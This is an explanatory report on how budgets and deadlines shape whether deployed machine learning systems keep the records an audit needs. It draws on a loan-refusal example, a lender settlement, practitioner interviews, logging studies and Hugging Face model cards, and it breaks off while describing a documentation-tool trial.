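# How commercial cost pressure affects whether deployed machine learning can be audited

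## What an audit needs and what the records cost

Machine learning systems are computer programs that derive their rules from data. Banks use them to approve or refuse loans, employers use them to rank job applicants, and software firms sell them as assistants that draft text. When a system produces a harmful or disputed result, an applicant's lawyer, a regulator, a journalist or the firm's own compliance staff may want to check what happened. They can only do this if the firm kept records. Keeping records takes time and money, and a firm usually decides which ones to keep long before any dispute, while working to a release date and a budget.

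The *Glossary of Terms* from the NTIA, a US federal agency for telecommunications policy, defines an AI audit as an evaluation of a system's performance or process against transparent criteria. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who employs them. Internal auditors work for the audited firm, external auditors work under contract to it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and newspapers, have no obligations to it. An audit can examine a system before release or review what it has already done, and the second kind depends most on old records.

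### Auditability and its neighbours

Auditability is the degree to which someone outside the team can check, from evidence, what a system did and whether it met a stated standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it similarly and includes documentation, traceable data and access to logs among its conditions.

Traceability is the narrower ability to link one output to the model version, input, settings and people that produced it. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, a 2026 paper on software engineering, compares the definitions in technical standards and observes that a traced record does not settle whether an action was justified. A loan file may show that a manager approved a model on 3 March, but the auditor must still judge whether the approval met the standard she had to apply.

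Auditability is different from transparency, which concerns what a firm publishes, and explainability, which concerns why a model gave a particular output, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A lender can publish forty pages about its model but keep no file on any applicant, and a lender that publishes nothing can still give regulators a full file on every applicant. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute, notes that explainable systems are easier to debug, document and audit. But if an auditor cannot find out which version of a model was running, even a model simple enough for anyone to read is of little use.

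### A rejected loan, eight months later

Suppose someone in the United States applies for a personal loan in March. A model scores the application below the lender's cutoff, and the lender sends a refusal. In November the applicant complains that the refusal was mistaken or discriminatory.

Part of the file should still exist. Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, sets a retention period (how long a firm must keep a record before deleting it) of 25 months for consumer loans. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, the US consumer finance regulator's text of the rule, the lender must keep the application, other recorded information that it used, the notice of refusal and the stated reasons. A lender whose computer decides mechanically may keep just the data that it entered, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* confirms. Neither text names the model version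 or the cutoff. An auditor would want both, and more:

| Record | In the loan case | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model that scored the application in March | Whether the model that the lender had tested and approved made the decision |
| Input | Income, debts and credit history as the model received them | Whether the model worked from correct facts |
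| Output | The score, and any reasons generated with it | Whether the model recommended refusal at all |
| Settings | The cutoff and any automatic-refusal rules then in force | Whether the same score would have passed a week earlier |
| Human edits | Any override or adjustment, with a name and a reason | Whether the model or an employee decided |
| Test results | Evaluations (tests of performance or risk), before and after release | Whether the lender had grounds to expect unfair refusals |

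An auditor who has the version, input and settings can recover a lost score by running an ordinary scoring model again. A language model, however, often picks its words partly at random, so a second run may produce a different answer. The minimum record is the smallest set of logs and documents from which an outsider could reconstruct a disputed output. Its contents therefore vary with the system.

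An auditor could query the model instead of reading the files. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least this "black-box" access, partly because it spares the firm from opening its code and data. It works well for a model still in service, but if the lender replaced the March model in June and kept no copy, queries in November test the wrong model. The input may also have come from another organisation, such as a credit bureau. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes research on "decision provenance", according to which accountability requires tracing data between organisations as well as inspecting the model.

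A real lender's files had several of these gaps, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports the office's settlement with Earnest Operations, which denied the allegations. According to the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's underwriters could in practice override the model on approval and price until 2018, and the firm had no practice for recording those decisions. Staff who refused an applicant chose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes omitted variables the model used. When a later model failed to generate a reason for a refusal, an employee had to supply one without any insight into why the model had refused. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group under a rule that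 looks neutral.

The settlement requires Earnest to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, and the outcome. Earnest must also list every lending model with its parameters, dates in use and fairness tests, and document human underwriting decisions. These requirements cover everything in the table. Earnest must keep records of decisions for four years, nearly twice the federal retention period.

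### The internal audit

The loan file serves an audit of one decision. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google, describes a five-stage procedure for auditing a whole product from inside the firm before launch. In scoping, auditors review the product's purpose and whom it might harm. In mapping, they find out who built each part and interview those people. They then collect the documents, including model cards, which briefly state a model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. In testing, they try to make the system fail, and in reflection, they and the engineers decide what to repair and whether to launch. The documents go into a design history file, an idea taken from the medical device industry, where US federal law requires manufacturers to keep one.

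Internal auditors can see training data and intermediate models, which firms often withhold from outsiders as trade secrets. But as Raji and colleagues concede, internal auditors also share an interest with the employer they are auditing. The documents they need may be spread across several teams or missing altogether, and auditors may require the team to write the missing ones after the fact. These are better than nothing, but they are weak evidence of what the team knew when it made its choices. Raji and colleagues worked through their audit procedure on two invented products, a smile-triggered photo booth and a child-abuse screening tool, so their paper has no measurements of the hours or delays an audit involves.

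### Five costs, and who bears them

The most obvious cost is engineering time. Someone must write the code that produces a log (a record the system writes automatically while it runs) and the documentation, which is the human account of a system's purpose, data, tests and limits. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a small software library to show that logging can require little code. An engineer can attach it to a training script in a few lines, but it is a proof of concept, and they did not time anyone using it. Human entries are harder to automate, since a manager still has to write down why she approved a release. Verma and colleagues report that developers who juggle several projects tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. The product team spends hours on records that it could have spent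 on features, while most of the benefit goes to compliance staff, regulators and the applicant.

A loan score is a handful of numbers, so storage and computing cost almost nothing. Language models need more of both. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a provider save the model's internal scores at each step of its output, so that an auditor can check whether the provider ran the model it advertised. The paper puts this at about one kilobyte per token (a word or piece of a word) and calls the overhead negligible, which is true for one answer. But a service that gives a million 1,000-token answers a day would add a terabyte daily, or about 240 terabytes over the eight months before our applicant complains. The operator pays for all of it, although only the few records that someone later disputes will ever matter to an outsider.

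Latency is the time between a request and the system's response. Careful logging adds to it, so users wait longer, while the benefit goes to whoever must later trust the log. In a hash chain, each log entry carries a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that later alterations can be detected. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that adding an entry this way took 93 times as long as appending to a plain list, but one processor core still recorded about 44,600 events a second, or roughly 22 microseconds each. That adds about 0.2 per cent to a model step of ten milliseconds. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing systems of this type slow down badly and lose data under heavy loads, and that its own design performed 10 to 25 times better. Latency is therefore a plausible reason for a very busy service to log less, but a poor one for a lender.

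Delaying a release can cost far more than any of this. Raji and colleagues call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", the opposite of how AI teams usually work. Aerospace and medical firms plan in stages that produce documents, whereas AI teams revise quickly and often don't write down requirements. A delay loses the firm sales and makes customers wait. The people who benefit are unaware that a faulty model would have harmed them.

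Unlike the other costs of keeping records, legal exposure arises because the records are useful to others, giving claimants and regulators evidence they can use against the firm. The allegations against Earnest drew on internal messages in which underwriters discussed individual colleagues' biases. Logs also hold personal data that someone could misuse, so Ojewale and colleagues advise firms to prefer metadata to raw text. However, keeping no records does not reliably protect a firm, since missing tests were also among the allegations against Earnest.

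Economists would call this an externality, a benefit or harm that falls on people outside a decision. Let *c* be the cost of a record, *b* its benefit to the firm and *e* its benefit to everyone else. The record is worth keeping if *b* + *e* exceeds *c*, but a firm that considers only its own accounts keeps it only if *b* exceeds *c*. The firm therefore does not keep records whose cost lies between *b* and *b* + *e*. Expected liability widens the gap, because the firm adds it to *c* even though much of the money would go to the person the firm had wronged. Customers cannot easily reward a careful lender either, because an applicant cannot see when applying what the file will contain months later.

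### Do records pay for themselves?

Many engineers would object that *b* is larger than this suggests. SE-ML's *Provide Audit Trails*, a guide to good practice in machine learning engineering, warns that teams struggle to work out what went wrong after a failure if they did not design for audit trails from the start. It recommends production logs that link each decision to a model and its training data, and argues that automatic reports improve communication between teams. A firm that can find the faulty version in an hour instead of a week saves a good deal of engineering time. Records may also help sales. Cen and Alur point to carmakers, whose claims about their vehicles carry more weight with buyers because outsiders check them.

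This argument is persuasive for some records and much less so for others. Engineers already track code versions, datasets and test scores because they need them. Ojewale and colleagues found that the usual tools serve developers' needs and often don't record who approved a change or why. A debugging log may also lose most of its value to the team once the bug is fixed, long before a complaint arrives. Firms are therefore likely to keep version histories without being asked, but to be careless about approvals, overrides and long retention. Neither SE-ML nor Ojewale and colleagues measured the savings, so the size of *b* is a guess.

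### Telling cost apart from other causes

A tight budget does not by itself explain why a record is missing. Secrecy, privacy or weak enforcement might explain the gap equally well, so each case below is judged on whether the evidence shows that cost was the cause.

Evidence that cost explains a missing record would be a statement made at the time that a team skipped it to save time or money, or a change in record-keeping when the price or deadline changed. Secrecy is the better explanation if the firm holds the record and refuses to show it. Privacy fits if the firm deleted personal data to limit what it held on people, even though storage was cheap. Weak enforcement fits if no rule required the record, or if a rule did but nobody checked. These causes can overlap. Verma and colleagues blame both the burden of documentation and unclear, loosely enforced requirements, and a firm may well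 find a task too expensive because nobody will punish it for skipping it.

Weak enforcement seems to explain Earnest's unrecorded overrides better than cost does. The settlement document contains no evidence that anyone weighed the expense, and a field for the underwriter's name and reason would have been cheap to add. Regulation B requires a lender to keep the information it has recorded, which does not help if nobody wrote the override down. Earnest's own written policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending rules, but according to the Attorney General's Office, the officer never received a certificate.

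## Machine learning teams under deadlines

Few firms face an investigation as thorough as the one into Earnest. Most evidence about which records teams skip comes from researchers who interview practitioners or read published code.

### What fourteen practitioners could show an auditor

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with fourteen people in the EU, held between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in banking, retail, transport, health and similar fields, and four did legal and compliance work in the audit industry. Six came from organisations with more than 10,000 staff and only one from a firm with fewer than 100. All had some experience of regulation, mainly the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

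Engineers are unlikely to tell a stranger frankly whether their employer breaks the rules, so Wang and Groth used vignettes, which are short invented scenarios, and asked participants what their teams would realistically do. In the first, a deployed model turns out to perform much worse for one group, such as older users. In the second, management wants to start using an outside dataset quickly, although nobody knows who collected it or why. In the third, a regulator asks for evidence that the training data meet legal standards, and participants had to say what they could hand over that day and what would take more work.

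Machine learning teams could hand over accuracy checks, some examples of bias tests and a basic account of where the data came from. Many admitted they would struggle to document the whole path from data collection to the deployed model. One engineer could only have shown "what we tested last month". A data scientist at a bank joked that recreating the full history of a dataset would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. The existing documents were also inconsistent, because teams kept them in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis and did not update them together. If the lender in the loan example worked like this, it could probably prove that its current model is accurate, but might not be able to show what data went into the version that scored the application in March.

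Deadlines came up most clearly in the first two scenarios. Participants said that repairing a model's performance for one group could require new data, redesigned inputs or special tests, all of which were hard to justify under a strict delivery schedule. "We want to fix it, but the business still wants the model live," said a data scientist at a bank. Several participants said they would block the undocumented dataset until it had legal clearance. Others conceded that teams sometimes put delivery first, and one engineer at a retailer said they might try the data anyway, knowing that this would not fully comply with the law.

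Participants also said that record-keeping rarely counts in performance reviews or project plans. One team diagrammed its data flows only "when something goes wrong". Another participant spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report explaining the team's technical work in plain language, which is the closest the study comes to a cost estimate.

A lack of time does not explain everything the participants described. Data passed between teams, and nobody was responsible for the whole path. At one company, engineers thought lawyers were reviewing certain procedures, while the lawyers thought the engineers had them under control. More time for documentation would not necessarily close that gap. Teams also seem to find the time when they believe somebody will check. Most participants said that audits, legal duties and fear of fines drove their work, and one whose employer could have been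 bankrupted by a large GDPR fine said the company was "extra careful" as a result.

### Who gains from writing things down

An earlier set of interviews covers money in more detail. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners on behalf of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of technology companies and civil society organisations. Twelve worked at companies that sell AI platforms, eight at large technology firms and four at consultancies. All of them already worked on documentation or on systems that needed it, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most of their colleagues.

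A startup founder called documentation a "luxury". A startup's chief technology officer reported being unable to justify hiring a risk manager, because the board would prefer another data scientist or more product features. Clients explicitly told some consultants not to prioritize documentation. These statements about budgets come closer than anything in Wang and Groth's interviews to showing that a firm considered the expense and decided against it.

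In larger firms, engineers often had little incentive to document their models. Documentation did not affect promotion, and people who remembered a model's details saw little reason to write them down before they left. One participant described a model that had changed many times within a few months before its owner quit, after which colleagues struggled to update the documentation. An engineer may therefore not write a record even when its value to the firm exceeds its cost, because she would have to spend an afternoon on work that helps a colleague two years later.

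Some firms responded by refusing to review a product for launch until its documentation was ready, or by making documentation a task on the team's list like any other. An engineer under the second arrangement said finishing the task was a reward in itself. In the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML, The Value of ML Documentation Webinar* (2021), Chang likewise recommended that managers include time for documentation in a project's scope. If records improve once managers allow time for them, a shortage of time was probably part of the problem. But a launch review also adds someone who checks the documentation, so any improvement that follows is equally good evidence that weak enforcement was to blame.

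Chang and Custis also found that organisations hesitated to reveal how their models worked. The Partnership on AI's *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation* lists losing trade secrets and exposing security weaknesses among firms' common concerns, along with time and money. Concerns about secrecy and security better explain why a firm would not publish documentation than why it would not keep any.

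Sometimes a team has little to write down because it never followed a formal procedure. The Partnership on AI mentions developers who adjust a model until the result "looks right". Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, who interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, report in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) that teams building products on language models often test them in a similar way. Many of those interviewed relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether its answers seem good. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these checks as a sensible response to systems whose output varies and whose quality is hard to score. They may well be right, but a vibe check leaves an auditor nothing to examine unless the tester records the questions, the answers and the model version.

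This also happens at rich firms. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. The study found that teams spent 76.6 per cent of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft could afford better records, so a shortage of money is not the obvious explanation, although a product team at a rich company can still be short of time.

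### What developers put in their logs

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines code rather than interviews, in which people may misremember or describe their employer kindly. It covers 85 projects on the code-sharing website GitHub, each using at least one of twenty code libraries for "responsible AI", meaning fairness, privacy, security, and transparency or explainability. The developers had already taken more interest in these issues than most. Even so, only 14 projects used fairness tools and 3 used security tools, while 26 used privacy tools and 47 used tools for explaining a model.

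Foalem and colleagues then collected 2,937 statements in the code that write something to a log, and sorted a random sample of 340 by what they recorded:

| What the statement recorded | Statements | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| General messages, mostly for debugging | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 48 | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| The model's learned weights | 15 | 4.4% |
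| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |
| Fairness, privacy or explainability measures | 0 | 0% |

The logs did not include comparisons of how a model treats different groups, the parameters for how strongly a method protects personal data, or scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. Unlogged results may still be saved elsewhere. Developers of one credit-risk project saved their fairness scores in a separate data file, which an auditor could rely on if someone kept it and recorded which model version it described.

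Habit seems a more likely explanation for this gap than lack of time, since programmers mostly write logs to find bugs. Developers who had computed a fairness score had already done the slow part of the test, which is choosing a suitable measure and finding data on the right groups. Logging the result would usually have taken another line or two of code.

Foalem and colleagues emailed 2,735 contributors to the projects to ask about reasons and received 22 replies. Twenty-one respondents agreed that logging for fairness is vital to an audit. Asked which measures they themselves considered, documented or logged, twenty named performance measures such as accuracy, and none named individual fairness, meaning whether a model treats similar people alike. One respondent blamed a lack of "top-down commitment". Foalem and colleagues mention low awareness, technical difficulty and competing priorities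 as barriers, but concede that they did not fully explore them. The response rate was 0.8 per cent, so the survey cannot show how common any of these reasons is.

Training logs would be of limited use to our loan applicant, who needs production logs like those SE-ML recommends in *Log Production Predictions with the Model's Version and Input Data*. Open-source developers seem to log deployment the least. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023) reports that 35.83 per cent of sampled log statements belonged to model training and 3.66 per cent to deployment. The sample came from 110 open-source applications, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on tracing data in language models.

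The deployment figure sounds worse than it is, because the percentages show where developers put their effort, not how many real decisions go unrecorded. A single log statement in a deployed system may run a million times a day and record every decision, whereas fifty statements in a training script may run once. Many open-source projects also never serve a customer.

AI coding agents should make lack of engineering time a weaker reason for leaving out logs. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 code changes by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source projects of all kinds. In 58.4 per cent of the projects, the agents changed logging less often than people did. Developers rarely gave agents explicit instructions about logging, and when they asked for it, the agents failed to comply 67 per cent of the time. People made 72.5 per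 cent of the later repairs to the logs, usually without mentioning the problem in a review. Newer agents may follow requests for logging more reliably, but developers still have to make them.

### Why tracing gets dearer when a team postpones it

A team that skips a record to meet a deadline may intend to add it later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), is the classic account of what happens next. It uses the idea of technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. A team takes on technical debt when it works quickly now in a way that makes later maintenance slower and more difficult. Sculley and colleagues accept that this is sometimes worthwhile, but they worry that machine learning creates debts that grow without engineers noticing.

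One example from Sculley and colleagues, the undeclared consumer, is directly relevant to audits. An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output as its own input without the knowledge of the people who run the model. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers naturally use the most convenient signal available, especially when working to a deadline.

Our lender might write every credit score to a shared table that any team can read. An engineer in marketing has a campaign due on Friday, so she uses the scores to choose who receives a credit card offer. The collections team uses them to decide which late payers to call first. Someone else builds a fraud model that uses the collections ranking as an input. None of them tells the team that runs the credit model. In June that team installs a new model, which scores some customers a little lower. The collections ranking changes,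 the fraud model starts to freeze more accounts, and the fraud team cannot see why, because nothing in its own code has changed.

When a customer complains about a frozen account, an auditor must trace the decision back from the fraud model to the collections ranking and then to the credit score, which requires the model version and input at each step. If the credit model is faulty, the auditor must also trace its scores forward to find everyone else they affected.

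Suppose that fourteen programs use the score, directly or through another program. If engineers had spent ten minutes registering each connection when they made it, the register would have taken 140 minutes. Without one, the auditor has to inspect every program that could have read the table. If there are 200 of these and each takes an hour, the search takes 200 hours, about 86 times as long. These numbers are invented, but the time needed for a register grows only with the number of programs that use the score, while a search takes longer as the firm adds software that might use it.

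Delay also destroys evidence. By November an engineer may have rewritten one of the programs, deleted another and left the company. Sculley and colleagues give examples of small facts someone must remember: developers logged one input incorrectly for a few days in September, a second has no data before 7 October, and a third needs different code before and after 1 November because the log format changed. An engineer can record each of these in a minute on the day. An auditor who doesn't know them when reconstructing the inputs will get the inputs wrong and may not realise it.

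The same invented figures show why a firm might postpone the work. Let *p* be the chance that anyone ever needs the trace. Postponing takes the firm less time on average if 200*p* hours is less than the 2.3 hours that the register would have taken, which is true when *p* is below about 1.2 per cent. A lender that expects no audit and few complaints may reasonably put *p* lower than that. The comparison with debt is imperfect here, because a borrower normally has to repay, whereas a firm that is never audited may never have to do the trace, leaving the customer with the frozen account without an answer.

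But the firm's own engineers, who were Sculley and colleagues' main concern, also need the trace, because they cannot safely improve a model without knowing what depends on it. Counting ordinary maintenance raises *p* considerably, so a well-run firm would restrict access to the table for its own benefit. Tools have also improved since 2015. Wang and Groth's participants valued commercial and open-source platforms that track model versions, but complained, as Ojewale and colleagues did, that the tools do not record why something changed.

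Sculley and colleagues drew on long experience at one company and did not measure how fast the effort of tracing grows. They acknowledge that there is no strict metric for technical debt, and that a team may have a lot of it and still work quickly. The mechanism they describe is convincing, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Has anyone measured a budget cut?

Interviews cannot show whether a team's record-keeping changed when its budget or deadline did. Participants talked about imaginary scenarios or recalled past projects, and Wang and Groth had no access to internal systems to verify these accounts. Participants may also find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit that nobody thought of keeping the record. Studies of code do not rely on participants' accounts, but they cannot show why a log statement is missing. Its author may have been rushed, careless or unaware that anyone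 would want it.

No published study appears to have measured how cutting a budget or bringing a release forward affects a firm's machine learning records. The closest evidence concerns software in general. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. One psychological explanation they describe is tunnelling, in which people who are short of time favour immediate goals over distant ones. Records for a future audit seem likely to be neglected, because a product can ship without them and no customer will immediately notice, but this is an inference because the review does not single out audit records.

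Kuutila and colleagues also found that time pressure usually arises from errors in estimating what a project will cost. If that holds for machine learning, some teams skip records because a manager planned badly rather than because the firm chose to save money. Experiments could help separate these causes, but they are rare and small. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a laboratory study of a tool that prompts developers to document their models, names the time limit as a major influence on participants' documentation. However, the limit was a constraint of the laboratory, and the study did not test its effect.

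A firm knows when it cut a team's budget or moved a launch date, so it could use its repositories to compare what the engineers logged and documented before and after. It could also compare that team with a similar one whose budget stayed the same. Outside researchers mostly have to work with open-source projects, many of which have no launch date or budget.

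## Model cards on Hugging Face

Anyone can read the documentation of a public model, while few outsiders can inspect a firm's internal files. Hugging Face, a US company, runs the largest public library of machine learning models, where people and organisations upload models for others to download. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2.94 million models there. Each model has its own page, which shows the uploader's description under the heading "Model Card".

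### What the 2019 proposal asked for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a model card of one or two pages with every released model, much as makers of electronic components publish datasheets. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Their card has nine sections. The paper does not estimate the work involved, so the last column of the table gives a rough estimate.

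| Section | What the developer should state | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Copying known facts |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses to avoid | Judgement |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that could affect performance | Judgement |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, the decision threshold, how much results vary | Writing, if the team has already tested the model |
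| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the team chose them, how it prepared them | Writing |
| Training data | The same for training data, or at least how groups are distributed in it | Writing, if the team kept records |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | New tests, and often new labels |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | Judgement, sometimes outside review |
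| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, advice to users | Judgement |

The quantitative analyses are the expensive part of a model card, because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups to test. Testing a face classifier on two genders, four age bands and the six skin types of a common medical scale gives 48 combinations. At 100 photographs each, the developer needs 4,800 reliably labeled photographs, including many of people who rarely appear in ordinary collections.

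Mitchell and colleagues ran into this problem too. Their sample card for a smile detector gives error rates by gender and age, and shows that when the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. But the card has no results by skin type, because the public photo collection they used didn't label it. They tested their second example, a detector of toxic comments, on artificial sentences with different identity terms swapped in. These sentences are cheap to produce, and they showed that the detector's first version performed badly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", but they cover only a narrow range of comments.

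The proposal also let firms keep some information secret. A developer with proprietary training data could disclose only the basic distribution of groups in it, and no developer had to reveal proprietary training techniques. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty.

A card describes a version of a model, not its individual decisions. In the loan case, an auditor could learn from the card which version the lender had tested, what cutoff it used, and what the results were for different groups. She would still need the lender's file on the applicant.

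### More cards, and more automatic ones

Liang, Rajani and colleagues, some of whom worked at Hugging Face, published the earliest large count in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face held 74,970 model repositories, the folders that contain a model and its files. Of these, 32,111 (42.8 per cent) had a card. But the models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads, so most models without cards had few users.

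By 2025 cards had become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67 per cent of 1.86 million models. The median card had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, point out that Hugging Face does not check a card's contents when someone publishes a model, so cards can be that short.

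Software generated many of the newer cards. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, training it further for a particular task. Laufer and colleagues found that the cards of these derivative models were, on average, about half as long as those of their parent models. About 30 per cent of derivative models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Those words appeared only on types of derivative that developers make with training software, so the software probably inserts them. A card is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2019 that a person documented the model.

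*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation, about 60 per cent mentioned bias or uses to avoid, and only about 20 per cent mentioned interpretability, meaning how a person could understand the model's workings. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, which makes it hard for an auditor to compare models.

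These studies do not show that evaluation became six times as common in three years, because they sampled different cards and measured evaluation differently. Liang and colleagues examined every card on the site, most of them for obscure models, and found an Evaluation section in 15.4 per cent. Among the 100 most downloaded models in 2022, the figure was 47 per cent. Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 cards to span different types and sizes of model. They gave credit for a superficial mention of evaluation, while Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect whole sections.

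Even the word counts are not comparable, because Liang and colleagues removed tables, code and links before counting. Erfan and colleagues used another method, a program that searches for particular labelled fields, and found that models with over 100 downloads had on average 19.5 per cent of the model-card information it searched for. Such a program may miss a good paragraph about limitations if it appears under an unexpected heading. The share of models with any card is the safest comparison, because both the 2022 and 2025 counts covered the whole library.

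### Are the blank sections the expensive ones?

Liang and colleagues give the clearest account of what uploaders leave out:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

If uploaders leave sections blank to avoid paying for experiments, the sections that need experiments should be empty and the others mostly full. The lack of separate results for different groups fits this prediction. Liang and colleagues found that evaluations tended to give one score for the whole test set, which can hide failures on a particular group. Bhat and colleagues rated 132 documents from Hugging Face, companies and GitHub on 22 yes-or-no questions, and found that 35 per cent discussed bias or ethics but fewer than 10 per cent supported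 the discussion with measurements.

The environmental impact section also comes close to a natural experiment on how effort affects what developers publish. Two tools for building models, AutoNLP and AutoTrain, estimate the carbon emissions from training and write the section themselves. Liang and colleagues traced 542 of the 639 environmental sections to these tools. The other 97 appear on only 0.3 per cent of all cards, so developers rarely published the section unless a tool wrote it for them. The saved effort may not be the whole reason, because the tools also spared developers from having to think of the subject.

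The need for experiments is a less convincing explanation for other blanks. Naming a use to avoid requires no test, yet only 32 per cent of the documents that Bhat and colleagues rated did so. A licence takes one line, but *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier count of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 32 per cent specified one. Developers already know many of their models' limitations, such as the longest text a model can accept. Even the Evaluation section often needs no new work, because developers usually measure overall accuracy during training. The low figure for citations may mean that many models have no paper to cite.

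A better predictor of which sections get filled in is whether the information already exists in a file. The Training section often lists settings that a developer or a program can copy from the training script. To write the sections on limitations and intended uses, someone has to think about what could go wrong. Liang and colleagues report that these two sections were the hardest to write, according to Hugging Face's own research with users. Writing them still takes time, but much less than collecting 4,800 labelled photographs.

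Developers may also prefer not to advertise weaknesses. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with 43 ethical requirements, drawn mostly from published guidelines, and suggested that developers may regard cards merely as marketing. One card reported an audit. None explained how the developer had made the model auditable or kept a log of changes to it, beyond version numbers and dates. Five of the cards were for models whose documentation earlier studies had praised, so the average card is probably worse. The performance figures that developers publish may also be too favourable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between claimed performance and performance in independent use.

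Legal caution can instead lead publishers to fill in a section. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2 per cent of the Limitations sections contained a disclaimer, compared with 11.6 per cent of Limitations sections across all cards. Some disclaimers made anyone who deployed the model responsible for reducing its risks. Such a disclaimer protects the publisher, but an auditor learns little from it about how the model behaves.

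### What forty minutes of writing achieved

If a good card attracts users, a developer has a selfish reason to write one. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether good cards do attract users. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, all of which had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the researchers also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

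The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They then set the change for the 42 models against the change for the comparison group, so that a general rise or fall in traffic would cancel out. They added the cards in two batches, a week apart:

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
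| First | 26 | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% | No significant change |

The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users. The second result is large but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.6 to 47.5 per cent. The larger first batch had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden one, but this is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and also applied to the comparison group. With so few models, a couple that became popular by chance could account for much of the difference between batches. Many downloads also come from automatic scripts, which do not choose a model by reading its card.

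At 40 minutes each, writing model cards for all 42,859 Hugging Face repositories that lacked one in 2022 would have taken about 28,600 hours, or roughly 14 people working for a year. A firm with one model to release could write its card in a morning, so lack of time is a poor excuse for having no card at all. But the 40 minutes covered only writing, not new tests on separate groups, and a writer outside the development team could not record facts that only its members knew.

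### Prompts and links to the code

Bhat and colleagues tried to make it easier for developers to document models as they worked. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to the notebook software in which data scientists write and run code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one, links to good examples and warns the user about empty sections before export. A traceability feature links sections of the card to the code they describe, so someone reading about data cleaning can jump to the code that did it.

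Sixteen people took part in the trial, eight with the tool and eight without. Each received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and document it. All had learned about the model card proposal beforehand.

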